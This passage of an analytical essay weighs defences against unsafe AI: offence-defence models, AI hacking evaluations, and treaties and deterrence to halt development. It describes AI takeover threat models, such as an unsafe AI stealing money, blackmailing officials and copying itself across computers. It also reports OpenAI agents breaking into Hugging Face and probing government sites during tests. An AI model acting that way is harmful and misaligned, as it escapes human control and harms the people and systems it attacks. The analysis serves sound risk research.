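Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not know how to align a capable AI. In that case, building a very capable AI is a good strategy for anyone who happens to share its goals, but nobody else can copy that strategy. This matters for the minimal aim because defence by copying requires many aligned systems roughly as capable as the attacker, even though it doesn't require a single system strong enough to stop all the others. A laboratory that can only make weak systems safe can't use this defence against a much stronger unsafe system.

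Some of the other failures would remain even if people had solved alignment:

- **Some values are easier to pursue.** An AI that cares only about the distant future can spend everything on it, while people also want houses and holidays. If people devote a tenth of their resources to long-run influence and the AI devotes all of its own, its share of the influence rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano expects this to happen only once, and thinks the majority might win some of it back, for instance by taxing savings.
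- **People are fragile.** An AI that doesn't need a living planet can threaten to release a plague. It could also leave people alive and change what they want, and AI systems that faithfully obey them would then pursue the new goals.
- **A minority can make threats that the majority can't copy.** The 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The 99% gain nothing by making the same threat, since they would be threatening what they want to keep.
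- **An attacker may not care whether anyone survives.** It can then use dangerous technologies that cautious people would avoid. Christiano worries less about this one, because he thinks it is much easier to kill everyone on purpose than by accident.

He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He adds that a large majority can simply stop a minority rather than having to copy it. That is a fair point, but stopping the minority is a form of prevention.

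Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of the eleven items on the list, argued that the problem was more basic, because an AI that defers to its users will also respect their mistakes, whereas an unaligned AI has no users to hold it back. Christiano replied that the users' wishes would include something like "get me influence that I can use later", which a capable AI could pursue well without waiting for detailed orders. Dai suspected him of using a narrow idea of people's wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe and a much broader one when arguing that it could compete. Christiano didn't accept this, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

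The assumption is also about shares of influence, which don't guarantee survival. People who own 99% of the world can still die of a disease that the other 1% paid to develop. The exceptions on Christiano's list therefore matter more than the assumption itself to anyone who only wants to avoid catastrophe.

### When both sides spend more

If AI makes everyone better at both attack and defence, the two effects may not cancel out, as Garfinkel and Dafoe show. A country that can afford a wall along only half its border gets little protection, because an enemy can go around it. Doubling the spending would close the gap. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian frontier, apparently partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

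They found a similar pattern in a simple model of hacking. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the defender fixes every flaw he finds. If each finds x flaws, the defender misses on average a fraction (100 − x)/100 of the flaws the attacker found, which leaves the attacker x(100 − x)/100 flaws to use.

| Flaws that each side finds | Share of the attacker's finds that the defender missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
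|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then it helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive". If it applies to AI, the world may have to get through a bad period before better tools make software much safer.

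The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If companies use AI to produce huge amounts of carelessly written software, new flaws could appear as fast as defenders fix old ones. But attackers and defenders might be using similar AI systems that tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defenders.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern, since a defender can't fill the sky with interceptors, and some missiles will get through however many both sides fire. Even in software, the later stages may not be safe enough. When each side has found 90 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still knows of nine that the defender has missed, and may need only one.

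### One weak field is enough

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, extend this problem beyond software. They argue that if winning in one field is enough to take over the world, an attacker who can win there will succeed however well people have defended the other fields. They call this the "single domain theorem". It is true more or less by definition, and the difficult part is knowing which fields are sufficient.

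Suppose an unsafe AI could attack in five fields: hacking, biology, propaganda, physical infrastructure and control of the economy. If people have a 95% chance of defending each field, and the fields are independent, the chance of defending all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If ten such AIs attacked one after another, and the outcome of each attack were independent of the others, the chance of defending all five fields every time would be about 8%.

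Layered defences help a lot. This is often called the Swiss cheese model, because each slice has holes but a stack may have no hole that goes all the way through. Suppose every field has two independent layers of defence, each with a 5% chance of failing. The chance of losing any one field falls to 0.25%, and the chance of holding all five rises to about 99%, or about 88% against ten attackers. But if whatever beats the first layer also beats the second, the second adds nothing, and the chance of holding all five against one attacker is still 77%.

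A layer of defence in the wrong place doesn't help much either. If people have a 99.9% chance of holding each of four fields and an 80% chance of holding the fifth, their overall chance is a little under 80%, and perfect security in the first four would only raise it to 80%.

Defenders also have to obey the law. Barten and Martin consider who might run a defensive AI:

- A security company can protect its clients' computers but usually can't break into anyone else's.
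- A police force can act once somebody has broken the law, and only on its own territory.
- An army or a secret service can act abroad, but the other country may treat this as an act of war.

An unsafe AI can steal money, blackmail officials and copy itself onto any computer it can break into. Defenders can legally raise money, hire staff and get help from the authorities. These advantages might well outweigh stolen bank accounts in a long contest, but they would help less in one that lasted a weekend.

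Some owners might want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better than people do. If it could take over without breaking any law, a law-abiding defensive AI couldn't stop it. Legislators could give defensive AI more freedom, but the public would then have to worry about how it might use that freedom.

### If the urn contains a black ball

Defence might also fail if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that no realistic protection is enough. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

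Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but the physicists of the 1930s didn't know that in advance. In the alternative history, anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the world's glass. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and couldn't be deterred. With today's population, that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

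Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have first left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the current state of the world, in which states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

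Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. He also doubts that reducing the number of would-be destroyers would help much. Since nobody knows how many it would take to devastate the world, he suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

Unsafe AI could be a black ball, or it could help somebody find one. In one respect it is worse than Bostrom's bomb, because a misaligned AI could cause destruction without anyone wanting it. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true of AI, well-behaved systems would not be enough by themselves, however many there were, and people would also need much stronger policing and international government. Bostrom concedes that both carry serious dangers.

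### The case for building defences first

Bostrom leaves open how often destruction is easier than protection, and people can try to influence this. He has long recommended what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more optimistic version called defensive acceleration. He wants people to put much more effort into technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and protection against infectious disease. One attraction of this approach is that nobody has to control everyone else. Clean indoor air, for example, makes a town harder to infect whoever the attacker is, and more pleasant to live in even without an attack.

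A commenter on Barten and Martin's essay thinks that defensive measures could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent better strategies than any defender. He expects them to provide months to years of safety, which he still considers worthwhile. Bostrom similarly accepts that protective technology can gain time, but says that it can't solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage over protection however advanced technology becomes.

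Optimists also appeal to history. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, so an ordinary criminal now has more computing power than the largest companies once owned. Yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable increase in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year has gone up and down since 1400 with almost no long-term trend, even though weapons have changed greatly. This may be because every attacker also has something to defend. For example, a hacker needs secure computers, and an invading army has to hold the territory it takes.

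Critics reply that these figures don't measure the offence-defence balance. Deaths in war may depend mostly on how much suffering a country will accept before it gives up. The First World War killed enormous numbers of people at a time when defence was unusually strong. Companies also put only as much on the internet as they think they can protect, so if defence had been weaker, there would have been less to steal. In cryptography, the balance did shift a long way towards defence. During the Second World War, teams of experts could break an enemy's codes, but today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break.

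That example is encouraging because the change favoured defenders, but it also means that people can't rely on the balance between attack and defence staying where it is. Historical averages hide how far that balance swings, and people couldn't recover from a large enough swing towards attackers. An attacking AI also doesn't necessarily have to defend against the same threats as its victims, since it can't catch a disease that it releases.

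### Hacking as the first test

AI can already be seen both attacking and defending in hacking. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done. Both networks had weak security and no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say how the model would do against a well-protected target.

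AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive research. Its security was much stronger, and no weaknesses had been planted deliberately. The attacker had to gain control of the research computers, starting without any passwords. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done this without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

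AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That missed prediction matters to defenders regardless of how dangerous these particular models are. Models went from always failing to always succeeding in one generation, so anyone waiting for partial successes would have had no warning.

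The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' security features was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected systems from the start. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

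A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. This is a low price for an attack, but we can't infer the offence-defence balance from it, because nobody knows what it would have cost to keep the model out. The network's owner could also have spent $168 to find the same weakness first. AISI tried something similar on its own research platform, where staff spent two weeks looking for faults with the help of several leading models. They found and fixed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

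Defenders benefit most if they get the best models before attackers do. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched Project Glasswing, an alliance with other companies, including rival laboratories, to test cyber security. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Since open models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, early access gives defenders roughly that long to prepare.

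That might be enough for a large bank, but probably not for a hospital whose software no longer gets updates. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't protect. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, which suggests that many organisations have had it for years without following it. Limited access also prevents small companies outside the programme from using the strongest tools to test their own networks. And it doesn't protect anyone from an AI that attacks during its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

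### Why biology may be harder

Good results in cyber security wouldn't show that people can defend themselves equally well against engineered diseases. A software company can write one fix and send it to a billion computers overnight, but protecting people from a new disease takes longer, because people have to identify the disease, develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it.

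The delay matters because infections can grow exponentially. If an attacker infects 100 people and cases double every five days, about 100,000 people will have caught the disease after 50 days, and about 105 million after 100 days. AI that cut the response time from 100 days to 50 would prevent nearly all of those infections, but an attacker could undo much of the benefit by starting the disease in many cities at once.

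Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring attackers today and hacking as moderately favouring them, though they call these ratings speculative. Defences against biological attacks are also harder to test. AISI could let a model attack the same simulated network a dozen times, but nobody can release a pathogen to see how well hospitals cope, so defenders will have much less evidence about whether these defences work.

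Attackers face difficulties too. Unlike a computer virus, a disease has to be physically made, which usually takes a laboratory, skilled workers and supplies. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that people don't buy machines to make their own. This may be among the best protections available, but it is a form of prevention, because it keeps the weapon out of the attacker's hands. It also works only if suppliers in every country take part.

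## Stopping unsafe AI by agreement, law and deterrence

A dangerous technology is easier to control through its suppliers when there are few of them, and very few companies can supply AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, according to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide. If the governments with power over this supply agreed to stop unsafe AI, they might not need a powerful AI to do it.

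### What consent changes

A system that stopped dangerous AI projects without their owners' consent would have to find every project, reach it, disable it, keep it disabled and avoid unacceptable harm. Consent makes all five tasks easier. The owner of a data centre tells inspectors where it is and lets them in. If the computers are being used in breach of the rules, the operator moves any hospital records elsewhere and then switches the computers off. The inspectors return the next month to check that they are still off. These inspections and shutdowns require many staff but no new technology.

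How much is left to do by force depends on who refuses:

| Who refuses to stop | What governments can already do | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| A company on their own territory | Inspect it, fine it, cut off its electricity | Enough trained inspectors |
| A small state that makes no chips | Stop selling it chips, impose sanctions | A way to stop smuggling |
| A great power that has signed an agreement but is secretly cheating | Spy on it, demand inspections | Evidence good enough to act on |
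| A great power that openly refuses | Threaten it, sabotage its projects | A way to stop it without a war |

Only the last row closely resembles the situation Yudkowsky assumes. P, the capability at which one system could stop everyone else despite opposition, falls each time a state drops its opposition. If the remaining states are weak enough, sanctions alone may stop them.

Stopping achieves less if only some countries agree to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but the two countries didn't restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

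### Many hands instead of one

Critch uses the term "pivotal process" for a large change that many institutions bring about in separate steps. His example is an "AI immune system". Engineers would make the whole internet much more secure, including satellites and household devices. They would also build a network of emitters that can use an electromagnetic pulse to shut down any computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters, and each state might install them on its own territory.

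Critch thinks this would be safer than having one laboratory do everything, because the world would change gradually. He also thinks it would be easier, since nobody would have to alarm the rest of the world or hire people willing to attack other companies. He doesn't predict that it would succeed, and he says the example needs many more details before it could make humanity safe.

Yudkowsky replied that somebody would still have to monitor every computer and use violence against countries that refused. That objection is hard to answer for pulse emitters, because wrecking a data centre in a country that never agreed to it is an attack on that country, no matter how many companies helped build the emitter. One commenter thought that non-nuclear emitters would need explosives, which would make them similar to missiles. He asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and the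 suspected AI were in China or Russia.

False alarms would be a problem even among allies. If the system watched a million groups of computers, and each had a one-in-a-million daily chance of being mistaken for a rogue AI, it would destroy a group by mistake about once a day.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a rogue AI could hack the system. One pointed out that engineers already build satellite computers that are practically impossible to hack, with fixed programs, very few inputs, and several separate processors that have to agree. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI would have to take in huge amounts of data and accept frequent updates, so it couldn't be nearly that simple. The software that decides when to fire an emitter probably wouldn't be secure, though the emitter itself might well be.

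Yudkowsky is right that dividing up the work doesn't remove the coercion, but consent removes much of it. A state that installs an emitter in its own territory and controls the switch coerces only its own companies, as states already do when they enforce the law. The remaining coercion falls on states that refuse, and the more states refuse, the more a pivotal process resembles the pivotal act it was supposed to replace.

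### What the draft treaty would ban

In 2017, MIRI hoped that an aligned AGI would end the danger from unsafe AI. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose a treaty that would end it without one. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prevented anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people knew how to build it safely.

The authors would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers use in training:

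| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an agreed list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

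The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using those models. The fourth rule exists because nobody can recall published weights, but governments might be able to prevent anyone from improving the models very much.

Better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power, so the treaty would also restrict research. The restrictions would cover work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

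### Finding the chips

The treaty measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies use to train AI. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s (around $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find these groups, register them and move them where necessary. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

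Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000. They aren't sure about sites with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find sites with close to 16 chips, governments would therefore need their own police forces, sales records, electricity data and informants. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

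Inspectors would then have to find out how people were using the chips. They could watch with cameras, measure power consumption, and repeat some of the declared work to see if the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow connections would prevent large-scale training while letting people keep using existing chatbots. If inspectors couldn't be confident about how chips were being used, the owners would have to switch them off.

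Research is harder to monitor because it leaves fewer traces. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to anyone who reports a secret project. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might work on a completely different kind of AI without anyone noticing.

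None of these methods needs an AI anywhere near P, but some require better technology than exists today. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop in-chip monitoring devices that could withstand a government's attempts to cheat. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

### Punishing a breach

If a country seemed to be cheating, others could ask for a short-notice inspection. The treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the request, and the country would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only if both agreed. Read literally, these rules would let either country block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty.

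The other country could still act on its own evidence. The treaty's first measures are sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it lets countries sabotage a dangerous project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacking countries would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop once the danger was over, and they couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government. Treaty members agree in advance not to retaliate, but that promise doesn't bind countries that never signed.

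A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making machines. It could still face attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could also install switches that would let each permanently disable the other's chips.

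They list other weaknesses too. The treaty would give up some of AI's benefits, sacrifice America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and give governments powers that they could abuse. Because the chips would still exist, a country that broke the treaty might soon be able to build a dangerous system. The most serious weakness is that the governments concerned don't currently want such a treaty. Scher and colleagues give many precedents, from naval limits in 1922 to chemical weapons inspections, which show that governments can agree to similar things. But they acknowledge that these precedents don't show that this treaty would work.

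### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on a similar threat without requiring an agreement to stop. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back from trying to dominate the others through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

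Deterrence has some advantages over a treaty. Governments don't have to trust one another or agree on whether AI is dangerous. A leader who thinks misaligned AI is science fiction can still worry about losing a ten-billion-dollar data centre. The means also already exist, because a missile can destroy a data centre without any help from AI, though governments may be unwilling to fire one.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith grants that this kind of deterrence could emerge fairly naturally from existing rivalries, but it seems to him dangerously unstable. For one thing, it works only while countries can't defend their AI projects well, and a country can protect a project by moving it underground and keeping copies of the work elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence is more stable in this respect, because missiles hidden in submarines can survive a first strike and nobody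 has a reliable defence against them.

Deterrence also weakens as AI development speeds up. Suppose spies have a 60% chance each year of discovering a secret project. A three-year project would have about a 6% chance (0.4³) of finishing undiscovered, while a one-year project would have a 40% chance.

A state that discovers a project has to decide whether it's dangerous enough to attack, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. Carlsmith thinks such a war might threaten humanity's future. But a treaty between rivals also needs some threat of attack, because there is no world police force to deal with a great power that expels the inspectors. He suggests that countries might even build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each is more confident the other couldn't get away with breaking the agreement.

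Besides sabotage and a voluntary treaty, Carlsmith considers a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply and military superiority, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. This plan needs less agreement at the start than a treaty, but it gives the coalition a great deal of power over everyone else.

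### How a limit on computing wears out

A limit on computing gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴, the treaty's ceiling, in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). If the number fell sixfold each year, the same drop would take about 2.6 years.

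Small groups of chips would become more dangerous in the same way. Sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so nobody worries about training a frontier model on them. After 4.2 years of threefold improvement they could reach the same capability in two years of training, and after 8.4 years in about a week. To prevent this, inspectors would have to keep lowering the number of chips that people may own without supervision:

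| Yearly fall in the operations needed | Until 10²⁴ does the work of 10²⁶ | Until one H100 does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.8-fold | 7.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.25-fold | 21 years | 12 years |

These rates are very uncertain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the necessary computing halves every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. This means it falls by a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At the central estimate, a secret project with a tenth of the computing of a developer that has paused would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years.

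An effective research ban could make the limit last much longer, as in the table's last row, and a shortage of chips for experiments would also slow progress. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Another invention like that could use up nearly two years of the treaty's safety margin before inspectors knew about it.

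AI that does research could speed up progress too. When Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty, they thought existing models didn't seem clearly capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. That assumption looks less safe after 2026, when AI agents beat experienced researchers' ideas on some measurable alignment problems. If a treaty started now, inspectors would have to check what people were asking existing models to do, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues think checking use would be much harder, and aren't sure how well it would work.

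Without new tools, a limit on computing might hold for a few years, but probably not for decades. Carlsmith similarly thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He doubts the coalition could do so for decades, because verifying a research ban in a rival country would take surveillance that he finds extremely frightening.

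AI could help extend the agreement by taking over much of the inspection, such as checking chip records or comparing declared work with electricity use. Cheats could use AI too, but they would have to do so with inspectors on site.

### Is it a race that everyone wants to stop?

Carlsmith argues that the race to build AI, which people often describe as a prisoner's dilemma, may be more like a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, so each will wait for the stag if he expects the other to wait, and chase a rabbit if he doesn't.

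In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Let a surviving world led by your country be worth 1, and extinction 0. Suppose that a shared world is worth the average of one led by you and one led by the rival, and that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values to your country are then:

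| What the countries do | If a world led by the rival is worth 0.5 | If it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Only your country races | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the rival races | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In the middle column, each country does best to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races, so a credible promise could keep both out of the race. In the last column, each does better by racing whatever its rival does, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. With these risks, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma once a country values a world led by its rival at less than about a ninth of a world it leads itself. Leaders who see the rival's victory as hardly better than extinction will therefore find it very hard to stop, even if they fully accept the danger.

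A government that doesn't accept the danger is even harder to persuade. If it puts its own risk at 5%, it values racing alone at 0.95, more than any shared world in the table. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a government might not even want an agreement that stopped everybody. Evidence about the risk may then matter more than inspectors, and AI below the danger threshold might be good at producing it.

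Carlsmith warns that countries can also end up racing because each is sure the other will cheat. Each will then think the other's racing proved it right.

### The price of waiting

Delay has drawbacks even if every country keeps its promises. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith also assumes a yearly risk of about 0.1% that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, ends civilisation or permanently ruins its future. He concludes that another year's delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight people give to future generations.

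The first few years would probably meet that standard easily, because researchers would begin with the easiest improvements. Suppose two years of work cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and each later year cut it by only 0.05 percentage points. By this measure, the first two years would clearly be worth it and the later ones would not, even though a 10% risk would remain. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for near-certainty. Scher and colleagues would like to see years of success in alignment research and a consensus before the restrictions end.

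Restarting safely is difficult too. Within one country, a company could show a regulator evidence that a new system was safe, much as an aircraft manufacturer does, and the regulator could approve the system without building one itself. Rival countries have no regulator neutral enough to do this. American officials would assume that any secrets they showed to an international body would reach Beijing, where they might help a hidden project. Carlsmith sees this as a serious obstacle to any agreement that lets development continue step by step. An agreement that stops everyone avoids most of the problem, but it leaves everyone without a plan for restarting.

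One solution would be for the countries to share everything and build AI together, but that would put the most powerful technology in the world under a single organisation. Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint include this concentration of power and the risk that democracies might give up their lead to authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that continuing on the current path would be worse, because a successful project to build superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the technology. This comparison is fair if such a project is likely to succeed soon, but weaker if several developers continue to have similar capabilities.

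### Why alignment wouldn't make law unnecessary

Suppose researchers solve alignment tomorrow and publish the method. Nine of the ten developers in the earlier example adopt it, but the tenth doesn't because he thinks it would slow him down. The world's chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is still about 10%. A law that forced him to use the method, and so made him as safe as the other nine, would raise that chance to about 90%.

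An aligned system can also do what a reckless owner wants. Scher and colleagues add that governments would need time to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power even if alignment proved easy. A working alignment method would make regulation easier, since officials could require it instead of imposing a blanket ban, but someone would still have to enforce the requirement.

Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about stopping unsafe AI either within a country or between countries, though he is more hopeful about the first. He thinks a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to prove its system safe at least as thoroughly as an airline or a nuclear power station does, and a neutral body should have to approve the evidence. This is far more than any AI company has to do at present. A government can enforce such a law with its existing courts and police, without superhuman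 technology. But the law wouldn't reach foreign developers, which is why Carlsmith regards international restraint as the hardest case.

### Political will in 2026

In 2026, some developers showed that they could pause temporarily. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its latest models again, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). By 1 December, AISI had tested a further OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Carlsmith calls such pauses individual restraint. A developer can pause without anyone else's permission, but this doesn't slow other developers down.

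Competition had already weakened another company's promise. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two proposals depend on competitors and governments.

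On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. It may still help regulators later by giving auditors some practice, but it wouldn't stop a careless developer.

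The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they would hold their next exchange by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so readers can infer little from the name about how worried either side is. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and China's calls it simply an AI dialogue. According to both announcements, the countries will discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

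On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned there should be "no illusions" about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

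Scher and colleagues list hotlines between the two governments among the steps that countries could take straight away, before any treaty. By that standard the dialogue is real progress, but the announced terms include no limit on training and no right to inspect a data centre. Carlsmith warns against judging what is possible from the current political mood, since AI may soon affect people's lives much more directly. He repeats a comparison with the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised at least 60 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. Governments could clearly afford to inspect a few thousand buildings if they were frightened enough. It is much harder to predict whether they will become frightened while a limit on computing can still hold.
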